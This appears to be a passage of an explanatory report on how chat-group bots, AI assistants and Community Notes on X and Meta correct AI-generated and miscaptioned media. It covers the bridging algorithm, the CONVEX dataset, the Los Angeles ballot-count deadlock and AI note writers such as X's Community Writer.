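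Cofacts replies to the person who asked, whereas Auntie Meiyu, another Taiwanese bot, was built to join a LINE group as a member. It compares the group's messages with existing fact-checks, including those from Cofacts, and posts a correction in the group when it finds a match. Everyone can see the correction, and members don't have to contradict their relatives themselves, although whoever invited the bot may still have to defend it. The group also sees the bot's mistakes, so if it matches a harmless message to the wrong fact-check, it embarrasses the sender in front of the family.

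A bot of this kind also has to read the conversation, which encryption is meant to prevent outsiders from doing. Agarwal and colleagues explored this problem with 21 WhatsApp users in India. They showed the users a mock-up of a group of friends in which someone forwarded the claim that all vaccinated people would die within two years. The imaginary bot privately asked each member for an opinion instead of announcing that the claim was false. It then posted an anonymous summary for the group to discuss.

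Participants liked the bot's neutrality and wanted their opinions to stay anonymous. They preferred to research a claim before giving an opinion but worried about the effort, and suggested that AI could help. They were divided over whether the bot should scan every message or wait for someone to flag one. With any such bot, scanning reduces members' privacy, while flagging may again make one person responsible for upsetting the group. Participants also thought discussion would be futile in groups where everyone already agreed.

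These interviews show what people think they would want. The bot was a mock-up, so the interviews can't show whether members would answer its questions or whether its summaries would make anyone's beliefs more accurate. For an AI-generated video with no visible flaws, the summary might contain 20 guesses based on the same clip.

### Asking an AI assistant

Members can now also ask a general AI assistant whether something is real. In WhatsApp groups, they can mention Meta AI, the assistant built into the app. Its reply comes within seconds and the other members can see it, which removes two weaknesses of the tipline. Asking the assistant whether a relative's video is real is also more polite than calling it fake.

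A tipline returns a fact-check made by a person, or makes the user wait for one, whereas an AI assistant replies whether or not anyone has checked the item. The assistant may find a published fact-check, but for a new video it may have little to go on except the visual details that mislead people. Those details can mislead the assistant too, as happened to Grok with the Netanyahu video.

A wrong answer of that kind could do more damage in a family chat than on a public platform, where strangers with better evidence can object. One case does not show how often assistants are wrong. To measure their error rate in private chats, researchers would have to send them synthetic and authentic files of known origin, compressed and cropped as forwarded media usually are, and count both false alarms and misses.

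## How Community Notes decides which corrections to show

A Community Note has to reach Helpful status before everyone can see it, while a correction in a chat group is visible to all members as soon as someone sends it, whether or not it is right. Community Notes applies the same rules to AI-generated pictures as to other misleading posts, and most research on those rules does not separate the two.

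### From a request to a draft

Suppose someone posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded airport as news. Another user doubts the picture and selects "Request Community Note". According to Chuai, Zhang and colleagues in *Request a Note* (2025), any account with a verified phone number can do this. When they collected their data in May 2025, a post needed five requests before X alerted its top writers, who could choose whether to write a note.

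To qualify as a top writer, a contributor must have at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones, and the difference must be at least 4% of all the notes they have written. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, describes these criteria. Of the people who wrote notes in June 2026, 3.5% qualified.

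Users had requested notes on about 2.4 million posts by May 2025, but only 6.3% of those posts had reached the five requests needed to trigger an alert. Of the English-language posts that did, 53.6% received a note. Many of them would have received one anyway, and Chuai and colleagues estimate that requests prompted a top writer's note on only about 12%. Political posts were less likely than others to receive a note. Requests now also help determine which posts X offers to AI note writers, the programs that draft and submit notes.

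Contributors can also write a note on any post without waiting for a request, but newcomers must first rate other people's notes until their ratings have matched the eventual outcomes often enough. A contributor writing about the airport picture might say that it is AI-generated and link to the account that first uploaded it with an AI label. Notes must cite an outside source. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers notes up to March 2025 and reports that at least 26% of them cited an established news outlet and 17% cited another post on X.

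A contributor who thinks the picture is an obvious joke can instead write a note arguing that the post needs no correction. About 27% of notes are of this kind, and X does not intend them for the public.

### Rating and the three states

Other contributors see the draft under the post and rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. They can also tick reasons for their rating, from a list of eight for helpful notes and ten for unhelpful ones. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) found that the most common reasons for rating a note helpful were that it was clear, addressed the claim and gave important context. Common complaints were that a note missed key points or contained opinion or bias.

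Every note starts as Needs More Ratings. If the algorithm finds enough agreement that the note is good, it becomes Currently Rated Helpful, and X shows it to everyone who comes across the post. If raters agree that the note is poor, it becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful and stays hidden. In practice, according to Miller and colleagues, a note needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful. Later ratings can change the result.

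"Needs More Ratings" is a misleading name, since it also covers notes that many contributors have rated without agreeing. In June 2026, 54% of the notes in this state had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings to become Helpful but not enough agreement, and more ratings may never help some of them. Most notes are in this state; about 85% of those that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied were undecided.

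### The formula

Before March 2022, X used a supermajority rule. A note became Helpful if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, so a large group of like-minded people could get any note published. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter (2022) introduced the replacement in *Birdwatch*, a paper that uses the system's original name.

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. It then tries to predict the rating that rater *u* gave to note *n*:

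predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

| Term | Meaning | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Baseline for the whole system | Raters' general tendency to choose Helpful |
| i_u | The rater's leniency | The habits of people who like almost every note, or almost none |
| f_u × f_n | The rater's viewpoint times the note's viewpoint | Approval or disapproval that depends on whose side the note seems to be on |
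| i_n | The note's quality | Approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain |

Each rater and each note has a viewpoint, represented by a positive or negative number. Multiplying the two numbers gives a product that raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

The algorithm places raters and notes along a line using only the ratings, with no data on raters' politics or which party a note favours. It places raters close together if they judge the same notes alike. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared raters' positions with political leanings they had estimated from the politicians each account follows. In the United States, the line closely matched the division between left and right, and in the 12 other countries they examined, it matched the main political divide.

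To find all these values, the algorithm looks for the set that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03 × (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The squared differences measure how badly the predictions fit. The other two parts penalize large values, which stops a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. The penalty weight for quality (0.15) is five times the weight for viewpoint (0.03). When either could explain why people liked a note, attributing the approval to viewpoint adds a smaller penalty. A note therefore gets a high quality value only if raters with different viewpoints like it. Wojcik and colleagues chose these weights because they would rather leave a good note hidden than show a bad one.

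Under the paper's thresholds, a note becomes Helpful if its quality score is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if the score is −0.08 or lower. A note between those values still needs more ratings.

The algorithm counts only some people's ratings. It leaves out people who have made fewer than ten ratings and notes that have received fewer than five, then calculates provisional results. Next it removes raters whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time, along with some people who have written poor notes, and recalculates the results. In 2022 these filters removed about half of the raters. The filters exclude careless and malicious people, but also people who are often in the minority, whether or not they are right.

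X has since added models for particular topics and groups, as well as further conditions for publication (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026, *Two Fault Lines*). One condition requires the note's own viewpoint score to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which directly excludes strongly one-sided notes. All the models still represent a viewpoint with a single number.

### Two notes with 90% approval

An invented example illustrates the effect. Two notes each have 20 ratings, 18 Helpful and two Not Helpful. Every rater belongs to Camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, or Camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. No rater is especially lenient or strict, and the baseline μ is 0.2. This leaves only each note's viewpoint and quality to calculate.

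| | Helpful ratings from Camp A | Helpful ratings from Camp B | Approval | Viewpoint | Quality | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | Needs More Ratings |
| Two-sided note | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.69 | Helpful |

For the one-sided note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.0 for members of Camp A and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0 for members of Camp B, exactly the ratings they gave. Viewpoint explains the whole difference between the camps. The note's quality, 0.30, is the average of the two camps' approval, 50%, minus the baseline of 0.2. The two-sided note averages 90% approval across the camps, so its quality is about 0.7. The old 84% rule would have published both notes.

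Extra support from Camp A would not rescue the one-sided note. If 1,000 of its members rated the note Helpful and the same two members of Camp B rejected it, its quality would still be about 0.30. (Real raters are spread along the line, so a result should seldom depend on two people.)

A note can also remain hidden because one camp never rates it. Suppose all 20 raters came from Camp A and 18 of them chose Helpful. The ratings cannot show whether the note is good or merely partisan, and the penalties result in a viewpoint of 0.58 and a quality of only 0.12. This can easily happen to a good note. Wojcik and colleagues found that contributors mostly rate notes on posts they come across during normal use of the app, so a post that circulates among one side's supporters will mostly attract raters from that side.

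### What the rule achieved

Twitter's researchers surveyed the platform's users to test the new approach. In December 2021, they compared notes chosen by several versions of the algorithm with notes chosen by the supermajority rule. The algorithm's choices seemed more informative, and a more politically diverse majority found them helpful. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw a highly scored note under a misleading post were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone.

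In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, outside researchers Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the change. Contributors became less cleanly divided into two opposing groups, although the share of their interactions that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers suggest that people may have started judging notes across party lines because only those judgements now helped to get notes published. But the number of contributors was also growing, and comparing two periods cannot rule out that or other causes.

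The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. Those from after the change scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. The bridging algorithm gave a final status to fewer notes than the majority rule did.

### The Los Angeles ballot count

The rule does the most harm when one camp rejects an accurate correction. In June 2026, posts on X alleged that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, claiming that an update of about 24,000 votes contained none for Spencer Pratt, the Republican favourite. Representative Anna Paulina Luna repeated the claim, and X's owner, Elon Musk, amplified a version of it.

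The evidence was a screenshot of a news website. In *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, McCullough (2026) traced the error to the Associated Press, which supplies vote totals to news sites. Its automated feed updated the totals for one group of candidates, including Mayor Karen Bass, exactly one minute before it updated those for another group, including Pratt. In the complete update, Pratt had received 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850. The county and the head of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, a member of the Trump administration, both said Pratt had gained votes in every update.

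In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes disputed the post's claim, and eight argued that it was true. People wrote most of the notes, and AI wrote 13 without human help. By 10 June, no note had reached Helpful status, so none of the posts had received a visible correction. A university dashboard that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

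The screenshot was authentic but miscaptioned, so this was not a case of AI-generated misinformation. However, an AI tool on X that drafts notes for people to edit at first wrongly confirmed that Pratt had received no votes in the batch, because the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed.

DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines had in effect vetoed a basic fact. This is the most likely explanation, and the formula would produce that result. A correction that everyone in one camp endorses and everyone in the other rejects gets a quality of 0.30, the same as the one-sided note in the example, however good its sources are. But DiResta reports only the notes' outcomes, not how raters of each viewpoint voted, so the party split is an inference.

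Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that during the 2024 US presidential campaign, election notes reached Helpful status less than half as often as notes overall. Readers who see no note on a post can't tell whether contributors disagreed about one, too few of them rated it, or nobody wrote one.

Raters can also deadlock over things other than politics. Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated the scores from 212.9 million ratings, placing each rater and note on two scales instead of one. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that caused little left–right disagreement, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement about institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second scale to the algorithm would not get the unpublished notes published, because their quality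 values are low whether the algorithm uses one scale or two.

DiResta attributes the Los Angeles deadlock to distrust of officials and the press, which seems to match this additional division among raters. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, however, raters split almost entirely between left and right on notes about elections. Both can be true if people's trust in election officials now depends on their party.

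If X instead published every note with enough support from one camp, the eight notes defending the false claim might also have appeared. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) argues that a correction from the crowd can persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers, and that requiring consensus makes the correction more legitimate.

### Why an AI-generated picture may be easier to agree on

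People can accept a note saying that the flooded airport is AI-generated without conceding a political point. Supporters of both parties can open the same link and see the AI label on the original upload. If both rate the note helpful, its viewpoint score will be close to zero and its quality score will be high. DiResta lists AI-generated images, along with scams and miracle cures, among the subjects on which Community Notes works very well because they have "no partisan constituency", but gives no figures for them.

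This is still a hypothesis. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes about AI and technology were published about twice as often as notes in general, but that category includes more than AI-generated media. Some AI-generated media also have eager supporters. A synthetic video of an election worker destroying ballots might divide raters as the Los Angeles screenshot did, and people who like its message could say it makes a fair point and needs no note. A proper test would compare notes on AI-generated and authentic media about the same political subject.

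The two camps may agree more easily about AI-generated pictures, but the algorithm, which corrects for partisan bias, cannot detect an error that both sides share. If raters on both sides had believed that the Netanyahu freeze-frame showed six fingers, a false note calling the video AI-generated could have scored well. The source linked in a note protects against this kind of mistake better than the variety of its raters does, but only if the raters open it.

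### Meta's version

Meta's *Community Notes*, a page last updated in September 2026, describes a similar process for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. So far, Meta publishes notes only in the United States, and it is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. Users can request notes, and contributors can write them. Each note must link to a source and can be up to 500 characters long. A note appears once enough people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

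Raters can only mark a note helpful or not helpful, and they cannot change a rating afterwards. A person's ratings start to count after the tenth, as in the original algorithm on X. If the software finds identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, contributors are asked whether the note fits those too. This could help with AI-generated pictures, which many accounts may repost unchanged. Contributors cannot add notes to private posts or messages, so the system cannot help in a family chat.

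An author who objects to a note on their post can ask for another review by different contributors, and the note stays visible in the meantime. New ratings can hide or restore the note during its first two weeks, after which its status is fixed. A note does not reduce the post's reach, but Meta notifies some of the people who reposted the post, commented on it or requested a note before the correction appeared.

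Meta explains the principle of its scoring but gives no formula or threshold, and says it is still working out how best to share information about its system. X publishes its code, notes and ratings, which allowed Bouchaud and Ramaciotti to reproduce its scores and measure which subjects end in deadlock.

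## How fast and how often Community Notes corrects AI-generated media

X publishes when each note was written and when its status changed, so outsiders can measure delays as well as outcomes. Chrysidis and colleagues used these records to build CONVEX, a dataset of 152,266 pairs of a note and the post it is about. All concern images or videos, and about 22,000 concern AI-generated ones.

### The CONVEX dataset

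The researchers started with the 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that called a post misleading. They searched these for words such as "photo" and "footage" and found about 113,000 notes on images and 134,000 on videos. They then tried to download the posts, but many were gone because users had deleted them or X had suspended the accounts. That left 66,135 pairs of notes and posts for images and 86,131 for videos.

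The researchers sorted the pairs into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media with a keyword rule and Google's model Gemma 3. If the two disagreed, Gemma was given both results and classified the pair again, and the researchers used the majority label of the three. Chrysidis and colleagues report in a supplement that the keyword rule found no match in 73.7% of pairs, so a single classification by Gemma decided those without a vote. When a post contained only a video, Gemma used just the text.

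In a manual check of 600 pairs, the labels for AI-generated videos were the least reliable. Among the video pairs, 75.6% were miscaptioned, 12.8% AI-generated and 9.3% edited. Notes on AI-generated media have become steadily more common, with jumps after new generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 were released.

### Later notes but more agreement

In the table, a decided note is one that moved from Needs More Ratings to either Helpful or Not Helpful. The last column can cover only decided notes, since most notes are never decided.

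| | Median hours to first note | Posts with a decided note | Decided notes rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated video | 11.3 | 36.2% | 81.4% |
| Edited video | 9.8 | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| AI-generated image | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Edited image | 8.5 | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| Miscaptioned image | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% |

Contributors took about two hours longer to write a first note on an AI-generated video than on a miscaptioned one. Raters were more likely to reach a decision about notes on AI-generated videos, and more likely to find them helpful. Each group had thousands of posts, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

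Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of posts that showed a correction to ordinary users, out of all posts that someone had written a note about. That share is about 29% for AI-generated videos and 21% for other videos.

AI-generated images had almost no such advantage. Their first notes also came later, but an estimated 21% had a visible correction, the same share as edited images and slightly more than the 19% for miscaptioned ones.

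AI-generated videos needed an average of 1.26 notes to get a decision, compared with about 1.40 for other videos. According to the paper's abstract, AI-generated content reaches consensus "more quickly" once flagged, but this is based on the number of notes, not the time taken, so the decisions may have taken just as long.

All these rates are high for Community Notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one. Notes about pictures may be easier to agree on, and CONVEX leaves out posts whose only notes defended the post. Its figures may also include notes that were decided on but later lost that status. The comparison between types of media is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

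Deleted posts distort the figures in the other direction. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that a visible note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post, which would raise a 10% deletion rate to about 18%. CONVEX cannot include these deleted posts, even though they had a visible correction. If people who post AI-generated videos are less willing to delete them than people who post miscaptioned footage, part of the AI-generated videos' advantage is an artefact of the missing posts.

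### Why raters might agree more about AI-generated videos

Chrysidis and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that AI-generated media contain visible flaws, which anyone can check once a note points them out. This could explain the result for videos, which have hundreds of frames where flaws can appear. But AI-generated images have flaws too, and raters agreed no more about those images than about edited ones. If agreement depends on flaws, it should also decline as generators improve. The consensus figures combine all years, so they can't show whether agreement has declined. However, detectors tested on CONVEX images did catch a shrinking share of the AI-generated ones between 2023 and 2025.

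The other explanation is that notes on AI-generated media often cite the same kind of evidence, such as an answer from an AI assistant. However, only 12.3% of notes on AI-generated videos name a particular AI system at all. Many of those name Sora, which probably identifies the generator and not a tool used to check the video. Even if raters had found every one of these notes helpful, the rest would have needed a Helpful share of about 79% to produce the overall 81%. That is still well above the 71% for other videos, so tool output can account for only a small part of the gap. (The calculation assumes that decided notes name AI systems about as often as other notes do.)

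AI-generated posts may also deal with less divisive subjects. An analysis that used a language model to classify 82,076 misleading posts on X found that 39% of the AI-generated posts were about politics, compared with 47% of the others. Entertainment accounted for 19% of the AI-generated posts and 10% of the others. If notes on all political posts succeeded half as often as other notes, much as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for election notes, the smaller share of politics would make notes on AI-generated posts only about 5% more likely to succeed. The difference in CONVEX was much larger, with AI-generated videos about 40% more likely than other videos to get a visible correction.

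A simpler possibility is that contributors mostly write notes about AI-generated videos that are easy to recognise, so raters would agree because they never see the difficult ones. CONVEX does not rule this out.

### How far AI-generated posts spread

Chrysidis and colleagues call a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were on average 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all noted image posts, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as common. Miscaptioned media were slightly less common among viral posts than elsewhere. AI-generated posts attracted relatively more likes, while miscaptioned posts attracted relatively more replies and reposts.

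The analysis of 82,076 posts gave a similar result after allowing for differences in topic, media type and account size. AI-generated misleading posts received about 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views than other misleading posts, even though the accounts that posted them had fewer followers (an average of about 596,000, compared with 882,000). A language model also rated them as less believable, giving 77% of them the lowest of three ratings, compared with 62% of the others. People may like and share an AI-generated video because it is funny, whether or not they believe it.

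Both comparisons cover only posts that contributors noted, which could exaggerate the difference. If people are slower to suspect an AI-generated video, it has to reach more viewers before one of them writes a note. AI-generated videos with few views would then be missing from the data more often than miscaptioned videos with few views, making AI-generated videos look more popular than they are. AI-generated videos also received their first notes later, which fits this explanation.

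### When readers see the note

A note is only a draft until it is rated Helpful. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, measured delays for notes of all kinds from January 2023 to May 2025. Half of the notes that became Helpful did so within 6.2 hours of being written. The median time from the original post to the first Helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the average was 65.7 hours. The average is much higher because some notes appear on posts that are weeks or months old. Laprevotte gives a shorter average of 26 hours.

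Chrysidis and colleagues do not report when notes on AI-generated media became visible. If the first note on an AI-generated video came 11.3 hours after the post and raters then needed the usual six hours or so, readers would typically have seen the correction about 17 hours after the post. This estimate is rough because the sum of two medians is not necessarily the median of the total time.

Most posts have had nearly all their views by the time a note appears. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated that half of a typical tweet's views come in the first 80 minutes and that about 95% of tweets get no significant number of views after 24 hours. Posts that receive notes keep getting views for longer than typical tweets because they are more popular, but Laprevotte cites studies in which notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened.

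### Too few ratings, too few writers

According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, and Meta has reported 6% for its own system. Disagreement between raters is one cause, but many notes simply run out of raters. The current version of X's algorithm scales its penalties so that each note in effect starts with about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing to its quality score. For a note with *k* real ratings, the score is approximately

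quality = average support × *k* / (*k* + 9)

Average support is the mean rating after subtracting the baseline, each rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, as in the earlier example, and both camps approve of a note at the same rate. If 90% approve, average support is 0.7 and the note needs 12 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40. If only 70% approve, average support is 0.5 and the note needs 36 ratings.

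Laprevotte recalculated the scores of about 530,000 undecided notes that met X's other main conditions for publication. About a third would eventually have passed the quality threshold if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings that counted after the first day.

Publishing notes after fewer ratings would increase coverage more than speed. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already published. On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. It would have published the notes they had in common a median of only 0.9 hours sooner than X did.

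To save much more time, contributors would have to write notes sooner, and that depends on a small group of people. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the most active 1% of contributors had written 28% of all notes, although this group has become less dominant since 2023 as more people have joined. The first note may come late if few of these contributors are interested in AI-generated media or if they are asleep when a fake appears. Late notes are also less likely to become Helpful, which makes the high success rate of notes on AI-generated videos more surprising. According to Miller and colleagues, X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025 to increase the supply of timely notes. Most of the CONVEX data predate this change.

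### What a visible note does to the spread

Several analyses have followed the same posts before and after a note appeared, though none of the results below is specific to AI-generated media. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues studied 237,677 posts with a total of more than 431 million reposts and found that visible notes reduced further spread by an average of 62%. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in posts that receive a note with the change over the same period in posts without one. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*, used the same kind of design and found that notes cut reposts by almost half.

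Another analysis, of 40,074 posts, estimated that after a note appeared, reposts fell by 46%, likes by 44%, replies by 23% and views by only 14%. Notes thus reduce sharing more than viewing, though people who see a post with its note can at least read the correction.

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier evaluation of the whole platform, found no effect. It compared posts from before and after October 2022, when notes became visible to everyone in the United States. Notes seemed to work at first, because misleading posts with a Helpful note received 35.5% fewer reposts than expected from the trend in misleading posts without one.

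The researchers then repeated the comparison with posts that contributors had described as accurate. X never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, so the rollout should not have affected these posts. Yet their reposts fell by 39.5% on the same measure. Something other than the notes had probably caused both declines. When the researchers compared the misleading posts directly with the accurate ones, the effect of the notes disappeared.

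These results are compatible with the later ones because they measure different things. The rollout study counted all the reposts a post received, including those from before the note, while the reductions given above from the later analyses cover only the period after the note appeared. In the rollout study's data, notes appeared an average of 2.23 days after the post in early 2023, and the fastest took 80 minutes.

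If 80% of reposts happen before the note appears and the note prevents 62% of the rest, it prevents about 12% of all reposts (0.20 × 62%). An effect this small would have been hard to detect in the rollout study, where the margin of error around the initial estimate of 35.5% ran from about 11% to 53%.

The effect is smaller still across all posts with proposed notes, because most of those posts never display one. If the same percentages applied to the AI-generated videos in CONVEX, where about 29% had a visible correction, notes would have prevented less than 4% of all reposts of those videos. Notes may also work less well on AI-generated videos that people share for fun, though no study has tested this, because people who never took a video seriously have little reason to stop sharing it after learning it is fake.

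### Fakes that nobody noted

CONVEX and the analysis of 82,076 posts include only posts with notes, so both leave out AI-generated videos that fooled everyone and those that many people recognised as AI-generated but nobody thought worth a note.

Suppose people post 1,000 misleading AI-generated videos. If contributors write notes on 500 of them and 29% of those get a visible correction, then 14.5% of all the videos are visibly corrected. If contributors write notes on only 50, the same 29% rate means about 1.5% are. CONVEX could not be used to tell the two cases apart, because the share of noted videos with a visible correction is the same in both.

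CONVEX bases its labels on the notes, so an authentic video that a contributor wrongly called AI-generated would probably be labeled AI-generated. If raters shared the mistake, the note would count as a successful correction.

To measure coverage, researchers would have to find misleading AI-generated posts without using notes, then check which had received one. Some have taken the first step. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-generated images in a large set of X posts about the 2024 US election. A tenth of the accounts that shared such images were responsible for 80% of them, so contributors who watched those accounts could find many fakes early. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube contained AI-generated content, and that more than 83% of these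 posts had no AI label.

Samples like these would include many fakes that contributors missed, but might leave out the most convincing ones, because whoever assembles the sample has to recognise a fake, by eye or with a detector, to count it.

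## Corrections written by AI and judged by people

Since September 2025, X has let programs as well as people write Community Notes. These AI note writers fetch posts through a public interface and submit drafts, which are labelled as AI-generated when contributors see them. People still rate the notes, and an AI-written note needs Helpful status under the same bridging algorithm as any other.

AI programs soon wrote just over half of the notes that readers see. In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts produced between 5% and 10% of each day's visible notes, according to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). By February 2026, the AI share was about 23%, Silverman and Mantzarlis reported in *Briefing* (2026) when they launched the *AI Community Notes tracker* at Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Mantzarlis expected the share to reach 50% by December. It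 reached that level in May, when eight accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes over three weeks, according to Indicator.

### Admission, quotas and feeds

A new program must pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent submissions before contributors can rate its notes. Miller and colleagues report that at least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. For the third check, a small language model trained on past notes and ratings scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. None of these checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published a note, and 19 of those are still active.

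After admission, a program's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided)

If 14 of a program's last 100 notes became Helpful, two became Not Helpful and 84 are undecided, its hit rate is 12%. It can then write about 110 notes a day. The daily limit is 50 notes at a hit rate of 10% and 500, the maximum, at 20%. If eight of a program's last ten decided notes were Not Helpful, the limit drops to two a day.

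The calculation can leave out undecided notes with few ratings, but it counts deadlocked notes with ten or more ratings against the program. A program will therefore lose quota if it keeps writing accurate corrections of divisive election rumours, and gain quota if it sticks to uncontroversial subjects.

Programs can choose only from four feeds of X posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or indirectly, for example by asking Grok whether a post is true. Indicator cites research that counted 447,083 posts in which users asked Grok to check another post between March and September 2025.

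| Feed | Posts per day | Signal from users | Median age of post | Posts with Helpful human notes that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests, strongest demand | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

New programs get only the small feed. To use the largest feed, a program needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the previous 90 days. Posts are therefore usually about ten hours old when they reach a new program, and have probably had most of their views by then.

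### Inside the Community Writer

The most productive AI note writer is the Community Writer, which X runs through several accounts. Miller and colleagues, who work for X, described it in a September 2026 paper, so the paper is X's own account of the system, although the code is public. Suppose the AI-generated picture of a flooded airport from the earlier example reaches one of the feeds.

The Community Writer first predicts whether a note on the post will be rated Helpful, based on the post's views, likes and content and its author's history. Because a note needs about ten ratings, it skips many posts that few people have seen. Only 17% of posts in the largest feed pass this filter. If the airport picture circulates in one small community, the Community Writer will probably skip it unless several members request a note, which can put the post in the smallest feed, where the filter is off.

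Two versions of Grok, one of them trained on Community Notes data, then research the post. Both can search the web and X and examine images and video. Either can decline to write a note, for instance if it finds no adequate source. Otherwise it writes up to three drafts, and the scoring model used for admission picks the best.

Next, three filters screen the draft. One is another version of Grok, trained to predict whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. The third takes screenshots of the post and the cited pages, including several frames of any video, and checks whether they match. If the draft says the picture really shows a flood in another city, the cited page must contain that exact picture. A note calling the picture AI-generated needs other evidence, such as the first upload with its AI label.

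If the program doesn't publish a note on a post less than 45 minutes old, it can try again 45 minutes later. It can also redraft a published note after one hour and again after three hours if the note is not yet Helpful, but it submits a new version only if that version differs meaningfully from the old one.

The program checks each note's ratings every minute, starting with the third minute. If a note seems likely to fail based on the ratings from each side, the program deletes it so that other raters don't have to rate it. Deleted notes still count against the program's quota.

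Miller and colleagues' counts for 2 to 29 June 2026 add up to about 240,000 drafts, 40,000 submissions and 3,600 Helpful notes. Every stage favours notes that raters are likely to agree on. Accuracy presumably helps, but an accurate note about the Los Angeles ballot count would have had little chance of being rated Helpful, and a party-line split in its early ratings would have been a reason for the program to delete it.

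### Whether AI adds notes or replaces them

In those four weeks, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, it was first 60% of the time, excluding notes that the program deleted. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones.

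Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people write. They report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. When an AI note has no human note beside it, they interpret this as a sign that contributors were satisfied. But nobody knows how many of those posts people would have corrected without the AI note.

The 86% increase means that for every 100 Helpful notes before the launch, there were 186 after it. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that X's six accounts wrote 55% of all Helpful notes in September 2026, so people wrote at most 45%, or about 84 of the 186. The number of Helpful notes written by people therefore seems to have fallen by at least 16%, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures cover slightly different periods.

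AI may not have caused the fall. The number of people writing at least one note a month had mostly declined in 2025, according to Indicator, and AI writers produced few notes before the end of that year. People also still submitted 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026. Either way, readers saw many more corrections than before.

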